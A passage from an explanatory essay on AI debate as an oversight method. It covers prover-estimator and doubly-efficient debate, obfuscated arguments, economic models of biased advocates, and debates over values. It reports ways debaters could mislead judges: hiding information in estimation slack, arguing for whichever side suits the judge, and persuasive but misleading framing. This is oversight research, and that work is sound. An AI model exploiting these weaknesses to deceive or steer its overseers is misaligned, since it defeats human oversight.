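One challenge to one step therefore takes about 20 million answers to the same question. This number grows with the square of K, so K = 10 would require about 2 billion.

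K is high when the choice is close. Suppose a procedure samples 100 possible futures for the branch and recommends opening it if at most 11 end in failure. When the true chance of failure is 10%, the procedure recommends opening the branch about 70% of the time, and when it is 13.3%, about 30%. A 3.3-point change in the chance of failure therefore changes the probability of a recommendation by 40 points, so K is about 12 and one challenge takes nearly 3 billion answers. For a question this simple, the owner would do far better to collect 2,600 samples directly. The protocol is meant for procedures with an enormous number of steps, and it saves the judge effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of that number.

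These constants come from a proof and should not be read as estimates of what a real debate would require. The Lean version uses different ones, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust those. For the caffeine review, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe sending the disputed question to human raters and checking whether the share who agree is close enough to Alice's figure. A hundred raters would be enough to tell 75% from 50%, but not 10% from 12%, which is the difference that matters to the shop owner.

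The proof also assumes that an honest Alice can estimate each probability to within 1/1,200, and the paper acknowledges that this may be too much to expect of AI systems predicting human judgement. But the judge tolerates some error, so Alice can adjust her estimates slightly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that she could use this freedom to pass the judge other information.

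### Errors that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impractical. A model may have learned shortcuts during training that let it solve a problem quickly, while an argument that a person could follow might be about as long as all the text the model was trained on. Forecasting is a plausible example. A model trained on a huge number of accounts of small businesses might estimate the branch's prospects in a second but be unable to explain its estimate.

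In recursive debate, such as the prime-counting game, the debaters don't have to write everything down, because the judge sees only the last sub-claim. This worked for primes because Bob could count the primes in each half himself. It fails if he cannot tell which sub-claim is false.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with a number that Alice falsely says is prime. If the number is small, such as 8,051, Bob can refute her by finding by trial that it is 83 × 97. But suppose it has hundreds of digits. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, which is far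 harder than running the test. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. This is an obfuscated argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

The same problem arises with plans. Alice might divide the plan for the new branch into 200 tasks and say of each that it will go smoothly. She and Bob may both know that projects like this one almost never go smoothly, yet not know which task will cause the trouble. If the rules make Bob pick one task to attack, he will probably pick one that goes well.

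*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of sub-problem her argument relies on. For example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to factor the product. If she can't, there is little reason to believe her about the ten ranges. This approach works only for some types of problem. It is hard to see how it would help with the 200 tasks, because Bob can't construct a future whose outcome he already knows.

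### Replacing refutation with estimates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed Bob's job. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides the claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

Next, Alice divides that sub-claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability of each. His new estimates imply a probability for the sub-claim she divided. If this differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains an amount proportional to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question directly, and that answer replaces Bob's new estimate. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest Alice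 still gains overall even if she catches Bob only at the end.

In the example of the large number, suppose that only one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know which range it is, so she will probably pick an empty one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten and he spreads his doubt evenly again, his estimate for each part is off by only 1 point, so she gains almost nothing from her obfuscated argument.

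Bob can likewise give each of the 200 tasks a 2% chance of going wrong without saying which will. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all of them go smoothly is then less than 2%. This is much closer to how a sensible adviser would criticise a long plan than hunting for one fatal step would be.

Graded rewards may also discourage a losing debater from gambling on a misleading argument. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters would do this under win-or-lose rules, because a debater who is already losing has nothing more to lose. They suggested that the judge award a score instead, so that a debater would be penalized for a move that makes its average result worse.

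But Bob can also defeat a good argument by being slightly pessimistic about every part of it. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. They calculate that ρ is 4 when the question is whether a majority of studies support a drug and two thirds of them do.

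The same calculation separates robust plans from fragile ones. If a plan has 20 tasks and every one must succeed, a single failure makes the plan fail, and ρ is 20. If any ten successes are enough, the plan fails only if at least 11 tasks fail, and ρ is 20/11, or about 1.8.

Stability is harder to achieve when the decision is close, even if the plan is simple. Suppose Alice's 10% chance of failure is the sum of five separate risks of two percentage points each. If she has underestimated one of them by two points, the total is 12% and the owner should choose plan B. Her argument needs all five estimates to be right, so ρ is 5. If the risks were one point each, she would have to underestimate four of them by two points before plan B became the better choice, and ρ would be 1.25.

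If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That seems fair when deciding whether to believe a claim. But rejecting a plan means taking some other course of action, which could be worse. For example, an operation in which every step has to go right may still be better than leaving the patient untreated.

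The guarantee has other limits. It covers the average over many questions, so it allows mistakes on individual ones. Bob's good strategy also depends on the strategy Alice has settled on. The bound on the computation he needs contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

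Bob's probabilities express his doubt about sub-claims that are already either true or false, such as whether a range contains a factor. The 10% in the owner's forecast has a different meaning, and dividing the claim "the branch has a 10% chance of failing" into sub-claims will not turn it into a definite failure or success. The debaters could use the protocol on the claim that the chance is below 11.7%, but then they need sub-claims about chances that a judge can answer with "yes" or "no".

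### A guarantee for each question

Li and colleagues later proved a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems, using the protocol that penalises fragile arguments. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and commits to an answer for each. If ρ is above the permitted limit, Bob points this out and she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random and they repeat the process on it. After d rounds, the judge answers the remaining sub-claim.

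Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which one is false. He can then use a standard optimisation method to work out how often to pick each one. If Alice's claim is false, each round gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking another false one, so his chance of catching her over d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If each claim rested on 99 papers, a full check would cover 99³, or about 970,000, items.

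An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every time, and Bob's random picks work against any dishonest Alice. But in prover-estimator debate, Bob must tailor his response to the Alice he faces. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when the best strategy doesn't depend on the opponent. Their guarantee also holds for each question separately. This matters to someone who decides only once, such as an owner opening a single branch, who gains little from knowing that the method is right about most branches.

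They also prove that no debate protocol can do much better if it only asks people for judgements and takes the answers as given. The number of judgements any such protocol needs grows in proportion to ρᵈ, so checking a fragile argument always takes many judgements. Robust arguments may not need a debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives methods for a single AI system to prove its result to a checker, provided that a small fraction of wrong answers from the oracle would not change the result. Much of the benefit seems to come from the robustness of the argument, whether or not there is an opponent.

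Running 190 debates is harmless only if the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly decided against an honest Alice in 1% of debates, she would have only a 15% chance of winning all 190. Allowing her an occasional loss would help only slightly, because a lying Alice might lose just one debate in 64. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but gives a true claim another chance to fail. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a person who questions a single model, but only for statements with a definite truth value.

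### What the owner can sample again

All of these protocols end with a person or process answering a small question, and the version for stochastic oracles requires them to answer it many times. Some questions about a plan allow this. If the debaters disagree about whether customers would like a new product, the owner can ask another hundred customers, and if they disagree about how often an oven breaks down, she can check the records of thousands of ovens. These questions have true answers that take work to find, and more sampling brings her closer to them.

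The owner cannot sample whether the competitor will cut its prices next spring, because next spring will happen only once. The owner can only sample something else instead, and each substitute changes what the debate establishes.

She could ask many retailers whether they expect a price cut. But if every retailer thinks the chance is 10%, they will all say "no", and Alice's 10% will look wrong. The share of people who expect an event is not its probability. She could ask each retailer for a probability instead, but then she would learn their average opinion, which may be mistaken.

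She can run a computer simulation as often as she likes, but she learns only how the simulation behaves. If its designers forgot about the competitor, the results won't account for it, even if she runs the simulation 20 million times.

Past cases are evidence, but there are rarely enough of them, and the debaters can argue about which ones count. For example, 14 of 100 branches might have failed across the country, and 9 of 100 in towns like this one. Bob would cite the first figure and Alice the second. The threshold of 11.7% lies between them, and with only 100 cases in each sample, chance could move either figure by three points or more.

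Taking more samples also doesn't correct errors that all the samples share. The theorem for stochastic oracles assumes that repeated answers are independent, but people who have read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that handling an oracle that is wrong about some questions is an open problem. An AI judge could supply 20 million answers much more cheaply than people, but every answer would come from the same model, so they could all share its errors.

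A judge's probabilities may also depend on how Alice divides the question. The owner might put the chance of failure at 10% when asked about it directly, but at 15% after thinking separately about price wars, staffing and rent. The recursive protocols assume that every acceptable way of dividing a claim leads to the same answer. If the owner's answer changes with the division, Alice can determine which plan wins by choosing how to divide the question.

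The best available standard for a one-off event may be the probability the owner would give after considering all the evidence. If so, the forecast depends on her reflection, much as her values do, and the debaters cannot sample her judgement because she has not formed it. Her values also affect how much the forecast matters. If losing $50,000 would hurt her as much as losing $60,000 appears to on paper, the threshold falls from 11.7% to 10%, and Alice no longer has a case even if the owner accepts Alice's figure. The owner cannot learn how much she would mind the loss from more evidence about the branch.

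### When the advantage is knowledge

Lechner and colleagues argue that an AI system's advantage over the judge is more likely to lie in facts it has learned about the world than in faster thinking, as most of the theory assumes. They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, or a quantum version of one, can efficiently simulate any physical computer. If so, even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the problems that complexity theorists consider hard. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

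*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same thesis. It argues that because human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, there should be a version of the AI system's reasoning that people can follow, even if it is much longer. The two positions are compatible. A pattern that a model learned from millions of examples may have a justification that people could check, but it would have to include the examples.

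The shop owner can make up for a lack of computing power more easily than a lack of knowledge. She can check a long calculation one step at a time using arithmetic she already knows. But if Alice's 10% comes from the records of thousands of shops that the owner has never seen, dividing the claim into smaller ones will not supply those records. Alice has to produce them, and the owner has to find out whether they are genuine and typical.

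Lechner and colleagues also model how the debaters learn, which most of the earlier theory leaves out. At first the debaters know only a set of standards that the judge might have. In each round they receive a question, Alice proposes an answer, they argue, and they hear the verdict. They never see the correct answer, whereas a weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained. If the owner consistently underestimates the danger of price wars, debaters who learn only from her verdicts will learn to underestimate it too, and Bob will stop raising it because the argument never wins.

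A single branch cannot show whether 10% was the right figure, but a developer could collect thousands of Alice's forecasts and check whether the events she gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. If they happened 20% of the time, the owner would have a reason to doubt Alice's figure however well she defended it. The model of Lechner and colleagues does not include this remedy. The records would cover only plans that somebody carried out, and they would build up slowly, since a new branch may take years to succeed or fail. A good record on ordinary shops would also be little evidence of her accuracy on a plan unlike any tried before.

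## How a judge should decide between two biased advocates

A judge sees only the evidence that the debaters choose to show. Even when one option is clearly better, the debater with the worse one will usually have a few good points, and a few may be all that either side has time to make. The judge therefore needs a rule for telling a strong case from a weak one that looks just as good. Economists have studied such rules since the 1980s, with lobbyists, lawyers and other interested parties as the advocates.

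### Eight cases against thirty-two

Heckett and Conitzer give the example of a politician deciding whether to raise the national minimum wage. She wants to know whether past increases more often went with higher or lower productivity. She believes there have been 40 increases, with 32 pointing one way and 8 the other, but she doesn't know which way the 32 point. She has no time to study all 40, so she asks two economists, one who wants the raise and one who opposes it, for four cases each. She checks all eight, and an economist who submits a case that doesn't support their side loses at once. Her checks make the evidence verifiable, so an economist can choose among real cases but cannot invent one.

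Both economists can supply four cases, so the politician learns nothing when they do. But the economist with 32 cases can choose four in 35,960 ways, while the one with 8 can do so in only 70. The politician can exploit this difference by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. Spelling has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit.

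A more effective rule ranks every possible bundle of four cases at random. The politician publishes the ranking, each economist submits a bundle, and the higher-ranked bundle wins. Both economists should submit the highest-ranked bundle they have, whatever the other does. The side with 8 cases wins only if the best bundle available to either economist happens to be one of its 70, and the probability of that is

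70 / (35,960 + 70) = 70 / 36,030 ≈ 0.2%.

The weaker side wins much less often when the bundles are larger. If each economist cited one case, the weaker side would win 8 times in 40, or 20% of the time. With two cases each it would win 5.3% of the time, and with three, 1.1%.

The politician recognises 200 periods from various countries' histories that an economist might cite, and these can be combined into about 65 million bundles. Nobody could rank them by hand, but a computer could use a published formula to turn each bundle into a random-looking number.

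### When each side knows what the other has

The politician can do better still if each economist knows which cases the other could cite. In Heckett and Conitzer's scheme, she "highlights" about 0.45% of the bundles at random, separately for each economist. A highlighted bundle beats an ordinary one. For every pair of highlighted bundles, she tosses a coin in advance to decide which wins. On average, the stronger side has about 162 highlighted bundles and the weaker side has 0.3. Even if the weaker side has one, the stronger side can search its own for one that beats it. The probability of a wrong verdict falls below 0.0035%, less than a fiftieth of the probability under the ranking.

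An economist who doesn't know the other's cases can't search in this way. Suppose the side that should win has at least m possible submissions and the other side has at most n. If the two sides know each other's evidence, the smallest achievable error falls faster than any fixed power of n/m as the imbalance grows. If they don't, the random ranking guarantees an error of at most n/(m + n), and Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which no rule can achieve an error below n/(2m). If m is 10,000 and n is 100, these bounds are about 1% and 0.5%.

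Extra evidence can even hurt the side that deserves to win. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, that side never loses if its only move is always the one that beats its opponent's only move. If it has all three moves instead, it no longer knows what the opponent holds, so it may choose badly, and no rule can bring the error below one in six.

Finding the best possible rule is hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed rule efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general. The check is also efficient only relative to the size of the game's full description, which in the minimum-wage example includes a table with 65 million rows and 65 million columns. The random rules avoid the search because they only have to be good, not perfect.

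### Numbers, merit and commitment

The random ranking identifies the side with more evidence, but that side is better only if the number of available arguments reflects merit. If 32 increases were followed by slightly higher productivity and 8 by economic collapse, the politician would be wrong to follow the majority. An advocate can cite more verifiable achievements for an applicant with a long career than for a brilliant beginner. The count also depends on what the judge accepts as a separate item, so a debater might gain by splitting one project into ten.

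The politician must also keep to her rule, and Heckett and Conitzer assume that she can. She might find this difficult once she has read the cases and found one much more striking than the rest. She would also struggle to explain to voters why a national wage policy depended on the spelling of Ecuador. A programmed judge could follow the formula without these difficulties. In longer debates, though, the best rule might reward Bob according to how he would have answered an argument that Alice never made, and the judge never sees that answer.

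### More considerations than turns

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), the judge forms a belief from the facts the debaters reveal, without using a formula. Both debaters know the state of the world and choose their answers simultaneously. The judge can make one check, such as comparing two menus, before favouring an answer. The error is the distance between that answer and the truth. For the question "Which restaurant should I go to?", Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring the error by how dissatisfied the diner would be, so a choice can be slightly or badly wrong. They also note that the debaters may have imperfect information about what the diner likes.

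Once both answers are fixed, the rest of the debate is a zero-sum game in which both sides see every argument, so it has a definite value under optimal play, which a debater can work out in advance for each pair of answers. The choice of answers is then a game that can be written as a table, with a row for each answer Alice could give, a column for each of Bob's, and the value of the resulting debate in each cell. If the speaking order is random and the rules treat both debaters alike, this game is symmetric, and neither debater has an advantage before the answers are chosen. If a Thai restaurant beats every alternative when both sides argue well, both debaters will name it. The diner might still have preferred a burger bar, if the case for it takes too long to make in the debate.

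Kovařík and Carey study a simple version of this problem that they call feature debate. The world is a list of features, and the answer depends on some of them. Each debater has N turns and truthfully reveals one feature per turn. The judge starts with correct probabilities for each state of the world and updates them correctly on each revealed feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

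If the answer depends on at most N features, optimal play leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With even one more feature, this can fail. Suppose a restaurant suits a party only if it is open, has a free table, fits the budget and can cater for an allergy. All four conditions hold, but the judge initially gives each a 50% chance. Alice can prove all four if she has four turns, but with only three she leaves the judge 50% sure that the restaurant is suitable, and Bob can keep the judge there by stating true but irrelevant facts, such as details of the decor.

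On other questions, the judge learns nothing about the answer until all the evidence is in. If several switches control one lamp and each reverses it, a judge who knows the positions of all but one still can't tell whether the lamp is on. A debater can also stall. For example, Bob reveals that inspectors closed the kitchen last month, and Alice has to use a turn to show that it has reopened. If an objection takes one turn to make and three to answer, Bob can use up Alice's time even if he has no real case.

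A judge can look for some of these failures without knowing the right answer by holding the debate twice and reversing the speaking order. If the judge ends at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, at least one of those beliefs is wrong by 20 percentage points or more. Kovařík and Carey recommend this comparison as a common-sense test. But a debate that passes it may still be misleading. For example, when Alice has three turns to prove four conditions, the judge ends at 50% whoever speaks first.

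Debates work better when the considerations are independent and add up, as they roughly do when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each debater then presents the strongest points first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge can stop early, once the losing side could not catch up even if all its remaining points were as strong as its last one. The remaining error comes from points that neither side had time to make.

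That error can reverse the decision. Suppose the diner initially thinks a restaurant is equally likely to be worth a visit or not. Alice has two reasons to go, one that multiplies the odds in favour by 8 and one that doubles them. Bob has six reasons to stay away, each halving the odds. On all the evidence, the odds are 16 to 64, or 1 to 4, and the diner should stay at home. But if each debater has two turns and gives one reason per turn, the odds are 16 to 4, or 4 to 1, in favour of going. Bob would need five turns to bring the odds below even.

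Unlike weighing the strongest points, which favours the side with a few good reasons, the random ranking favours the side with many. Alice can make only one bundle of two reasons and Bob can make 15, so Bob would win 15 times out of 16. That is the right result here, but he would win just as often if each of his reasons lowered the odds by only 10%, in which case the full evidence would favour the visit by more than 8 to 1. To choose between these rules, the judge needs some idea of how the evidence is distributed before hearing any of it.

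Kovařík and Carey also show that a short debate can reach an approximately right answer if the importance of the considerations falls fast enough. In their example, each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. With 16 arguments per side, the error is at most a sixteenth of the largest possible difference between answers.

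### What silence tells the judge

The judge in a feature debate takes every fact at face value and doesn't consider why a debater left something out. A more suspicious judge can learn from the omissions. For example, a customer who sees no hygiene score in a restaurant's window may assume it is the lowest possible. Any owner with a better score then has a reason to display it, so the customer can learn the score from the owner alone, even though the owner is biased.

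Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when a decision-maker needs competing parties as well as her own suspicion. If she is strategically sophisticated and knows both which facts matter and what the parties want, she may not need a second party. If she lacks that knowledge, competition can replace some or all of it, provided the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, some party must want it known. If a fact favours Bali over Alaska, Alice or Bob will want to mention it, so the traveller doesn't have to infer it from the other's silence.

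Competition doesn't bring out a fact that no party gains from revealing. If Bali and Alaska both cost more than the traveller can afford, neither debater improves its chances by saying so. The traveller doesn't need that fact to choose between the two, but does need it to decide whether to go anywhere. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

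Emons and Fluet, in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, find that opposed parties who pay to report facts typically never reveal everything. The decision-maker may get a better result by barring one of them from reporting.

A limit on the number of arguments has a similar effect, and the judge can partly make up for it by considering which arguments the debaters choose. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) imagine two friends arguing about which of two television channels has better programmes. An expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, naming the better channel that day. The listener wants to pick the channel that is better on most days, but has time to hear only two reports. The debaters can't misquote a report, and each can cite only reports that favour their own channel.

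There are 32 possible sets of reports, and the natural way to measure a rule is to count how many of them lead to the wrong verdict. If Alice alone speaks and wins by citing any two favourable reports, the listener is wrong in the 10 sets where exactly two days favour her, because two out of five is not a majority. The listener does better by letting her win only if she cites two favourable reports from Monday to Wednesday, or both from Thursday and Friday. Any three favourable days include such a pair, so Alice always wins when she should. She wins wrongly only when she has exactly two favourable days and they form one of the four accepted pairs, so this rule leads to four mistakes, the fewest possible with one speaker.

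Adding a second speaker doesn't automatically improve on this. If Alice and Bob each cite one report simultaneously, the best rule makes five mistakes. If Bob replies after hearing Alice, the best rule makes three. With the days in order, one such rule is:

| If Alice cites | Bob wins only if he cites |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
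| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Each report carries the same amount of evidence, yet Wednesday's report defeats Tuesday's but not Monday's, because Bob's choice of reply also reveals what he could not say. If Alice cites Monday and Bob replies with anything but Tuesday, the listener infers that Tuesday's report is against him.

People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students in Tel Aviv whether Wednesday or Thursday was the better reply to Tuesday, and about 69% chose Wednesday. They asked another group of 38 students to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok by citing evidence of improvement in one of four other capitals. Half chose Manila, the nearest, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels.

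But the best rule is hard to state in ordinary words, and simpler rules can remove the advantage of having two speakers. Suppose the listener requires only that Bob answer a city in the Far East with another city in the Far East, and a city outside it with another city outside it. That rule leads to seven mistakes. Requiring a single speaker to cite two cities from the same group leads to only four.

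Commitment matters here too. Glazer and Rubinstein show that a listener who never promised to follow the best rule could still have no reason to depart from it once the debaters expect it. But the same game has another equilibrium, which they call particularly natural, in which each debater cites the first suitable report in order and the listener makes seven mistakes. Announcing the best rule beforehand is a way to avoid this second equilibrium.

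### Who looks for the evidence

The models so far assume that the debaters already have their evidence. In practice, an economist has to find the 32 cases, and an AI system has to use computation to search for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why it can make sense to employ two partisans to gather evidence instead of one impartial investigator.

Suppose the politician can raise the minimum wage, cut it or leave it alone, and can pay an investigator only according to what she decides. She changes the wage if she has evidence on only one side, and leaves it alone if she has evidence on both sides or neither. Suppose also that each search has a 40% chance of finding evidence. An investigator who is paid whenever the wage changes has a 40% chance of payment after searching one side, and a 48% chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) after searching both. The second search adds only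 8 percentage points because it may turn up evidence that cancels out what the first one found.

Suppose the politician instead hires one advocate for a raise and one for a cut, and pays each only if the decision goes their way. An advocate who doesn't search is never paid. One who searches has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance of being paid, even if the other advocate also searches. The same payment therefore gives each advocate three times the incentive to search that the investigator had for the second search. An AI debater trained only to win is in the same position as these advocates.

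The argument assumes that the judge cannot pay directly for information but can commit to payments that depend on her decision. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) drops the second assumption and lets the judge do whatever seems best once she has heard the evidence. In this model, each expert may search less because the other is searching, and the judge may prefer to hear from only one biased expert, even if another with the opposite bias is available.

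### Claims the judge cannot check

All of these results rely on evidence that the judge can verify. If the judge can check nothing, each debater can make the same claims whatever the facts are. When Alice and Bob care only about winning, they then play the same game whether Alice's option or Bob's is better. If both play optimally, Alice's chance of winning is the same in either case, so the verdict gives the judge no information about which option is better. Facts affect the minimum-wage debate because they determine which bundles each economist can submit, and they affected the prime-counting debate because the judge could see that 15 is 3 times 5.

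Yet consulting several advisers can help even when their statements can't be verified, as Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari note in reviewing earlier work. The advisers in such models care about more than winning. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), two informed experts advise a decision-maker, and each prefers a decision somewhat different from the one that is best for her. For example, a general may want a defence budget 5% larger than the minister would choose, but not one twice as large. The general's recommendation therefore depends on the facts, and the minister can learn something from it.

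Consulting both experts is always worthwhile if their biases are opposed. If one wants the budget a little higher and the other a little lower, the minister can use each to check the other. She cannot learn everything from one statement by each, but an extended debate with rebuttals may let her. If both experts want a larger budget, the second adds nothing useful. The result for opposed biases does not carry over directly to AI debaters, because a debater rewarded only for winning has no preference about how far the decision goes.

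Many real claims fall between these extremes, because lying is possible but carries a penalty. Vaccari (2023) studies this case with two equally informed advisers who have conflicting interests. If the penalty is high enough to deter any misreporting, the decision-maker can always make the right choice, but in many cases it is low enough that an adviser may still misreport. For an AI debater, the penalty is the risk that the opponent will expose the lie, and that risk depends on what the judge can check.

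The judge doesn't have to check every claim. For the five television reports, Glazer and Rubinstein describe a different rule under which the judge makes no mistakes. Alice names three days when she says her channel was better, without showing any reports. Bob wins only if he can show a report in his favour from one of those days. If Alice's channel was better on three days, she can name those and Bob has nothing to show. Otherwise, any three days she names include at least one when Bob's channel was better, and he can show that report. The judge reads at most one report, compared with two under the rules that led to three or more mistakes.

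Alice hasn't proved her claim, but Bob could disprove it if it were false. AI debate relies on the same arrangement, which works here because a single report is enough to refute her. No such report exists for a forecast about next spring. And if neither channel is actually better, Alice has made no false claim for Bob to refute.

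## What winning means when the dispute is about values

The shop owner now has to decide whether to open on Sundays. Alice argues for opening and Bob for staying closed. They agree that opening would add $12,000 a year to the owner's profit, that two employees would have to work most Sundays, which they normally spend with their children, and that neither employee would resign. They disagree only about whether the extra profit is worth the employees' lost Sundays, and no fact about the shop can settle that.

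The debaters are still rewarded only for winning, so training strengthens whatever moves the verdict. When the dispute is about a fact, honest debaters are supposed to have an advantage because they can expose their opponents' false claims. But Bob can't expose "you should open on Sundays" as false, so he can only make the case for staying closed more appealing. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* states the hope behind debate as a hypothesis that the arguments people find most convincing lead to true, useful answers. If neither answer is true, they can be judged only by their usefulness, and the owner decides what counts as useful.

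Both debaters can sway the judge using only true statements. An extra $12,000 a year is the same as $231 per Sunday, so Alice will quote the first figure and Bob the second. Irving and Askell give an uglier example of an effective method, in which a system learns to phrase policy arguments in coded racial language because that makes them sound more convincing. Such a system need not intend to deceive anyone, since it may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate highest.

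*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares competitive debate with what economists call cheap talk, in which senders face no penalty for sending a message. Such games have a "babbling" equilibrium, where messages are unrelated to the truth because the senders want to persuade rather than inform. The proof concerns questions with a correct answer. In the shop, Alice would take a risk by misquoting the accounts, but she risks nothing by telling the owner what to do.

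### What honesty can still mean

The owner can still insist on true premises, and the debate gives her a way to enforce that. If Alice says opening would bring in $20,000, Bob can point to the estimate they both worked from.

A debater can argue against its own belief without lying. Carro and colleagues follow philosophers who hold that a lie requires the speaker to believe the claim is false. If Alice misreads the estimate and reports $15,000, she has said something false but has not lied. If she thinks the shop should stay closed but argues for opening with accurate figures, she has said nothing false. She would lie only if she told the owner that she herself favoured opening.

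The game penalises Alice for the misreading, because Bob can expose it, but not for the insincerity, because the verdict doesn't depend on what she believes. Carro and colleagues point out that this matters even when a correct answer exists. A debater who sincerely believes the wrong answer may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one, so the judge can't rely on lying being harder than arguing honestly. When the researchers let models choose a side, the models tended to choose the one that suited the judge described to them, even if it contradicted their earlier answers.

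How much the owner should care about Alice's sincerity depends on what they are debating. If the question is whether customers would come on Sundays, an expert's sincere belief is evidence. Alice's belief may also be evidence of what the owner would want after thinking it over, if Alice has learned a good deal about the owner. But if no answer is correct, Alice's belief only shows which outcome Alice favours, and the owner has little reason to adopt her software's preferences.

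Irving and colleagues suggested uncovering insincerity by giving each debater access to the other's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally) from earlier turns. They expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob could then see that Alice actually favours staying closed, but the owner could not, and would have to decide whether to take Bob's word.

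Honesty can also mean giving a fair account of the trade-off. A zero-sum game gives neither debater a reason to do this, though two one-sided accounts may add up to a fair one. If Alice compares a year's profit with a single lost Sunday, Bob can compare the two over the same period. Irving and colleagues would tell the judge to punish behaviour that the opponent shows to be misleading, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. This penalty doesn't require a correct answer, but it does require some agreement about what is relevant. For example, Alice's failure to mention that the shop's neighbours enjoy a quiet street on Sundays is misleading only if their peace matters to the owner.

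An experimenter can test for some kinds of unfairness without knowing the right decision. Irving and Askell describe a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned White-sounding or African American-sounding names to around 5,000 résumés and sent them to real employers. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. Irving and Askell propose adding a few steps of debate to see whether judges discriminate less when someone has to state the argument against a candidate openly. The shop owner's decision can be tested in the same way. If she decides to open when she hears "$12,000 a year" but to stay closed when she hears "$231 per Sunday", which is about the same amount, the debate has gone wrong, whichever decision is better.

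### Persuasion and deliberation

In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the philosophers of argument Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classify dialogues by how they start and what they are for. A persuasion dialogue starts from conflicting points of view and aims to settle the disagreement, with each participant trying to convince the other. A deliberation starts from a need for action and aims to decide what to do.

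AI debate resembles persuasion, except that the debaters try to convince a judge rather than each other. The shop owner, though, needs a deliberation. Partway through, Alice might say, "What if you opened only in December?" That could bring in a good part of the money and take up only four or five Sundays. Her suggestion would be valuable in a deliberation, but under the 2018 rules she would lose for abandoning her original answer.

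That rule makes sense when the debaters know more than the judge about everything that matters. In a dispute about values, the owner has some of the information the debaters lack. She may realise only when the debaters press her that she minds losing a whole year of Sundays but not a few. Alice cannot open with a compromise that depends on something the owner hasn't yet worked out.

Letting the judge speak would help. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between computer scientists in which a lay judge sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so the misunderstanding was never corrected. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who read the transcript identified the honest debater. Misunderstandings about what the judge cares about are at least as likely as misunderstandings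 about complexity theory. But if the judge reveals her values, both debaters also learn which appeals will work on her.

### Arguments that depend on a ranking of values

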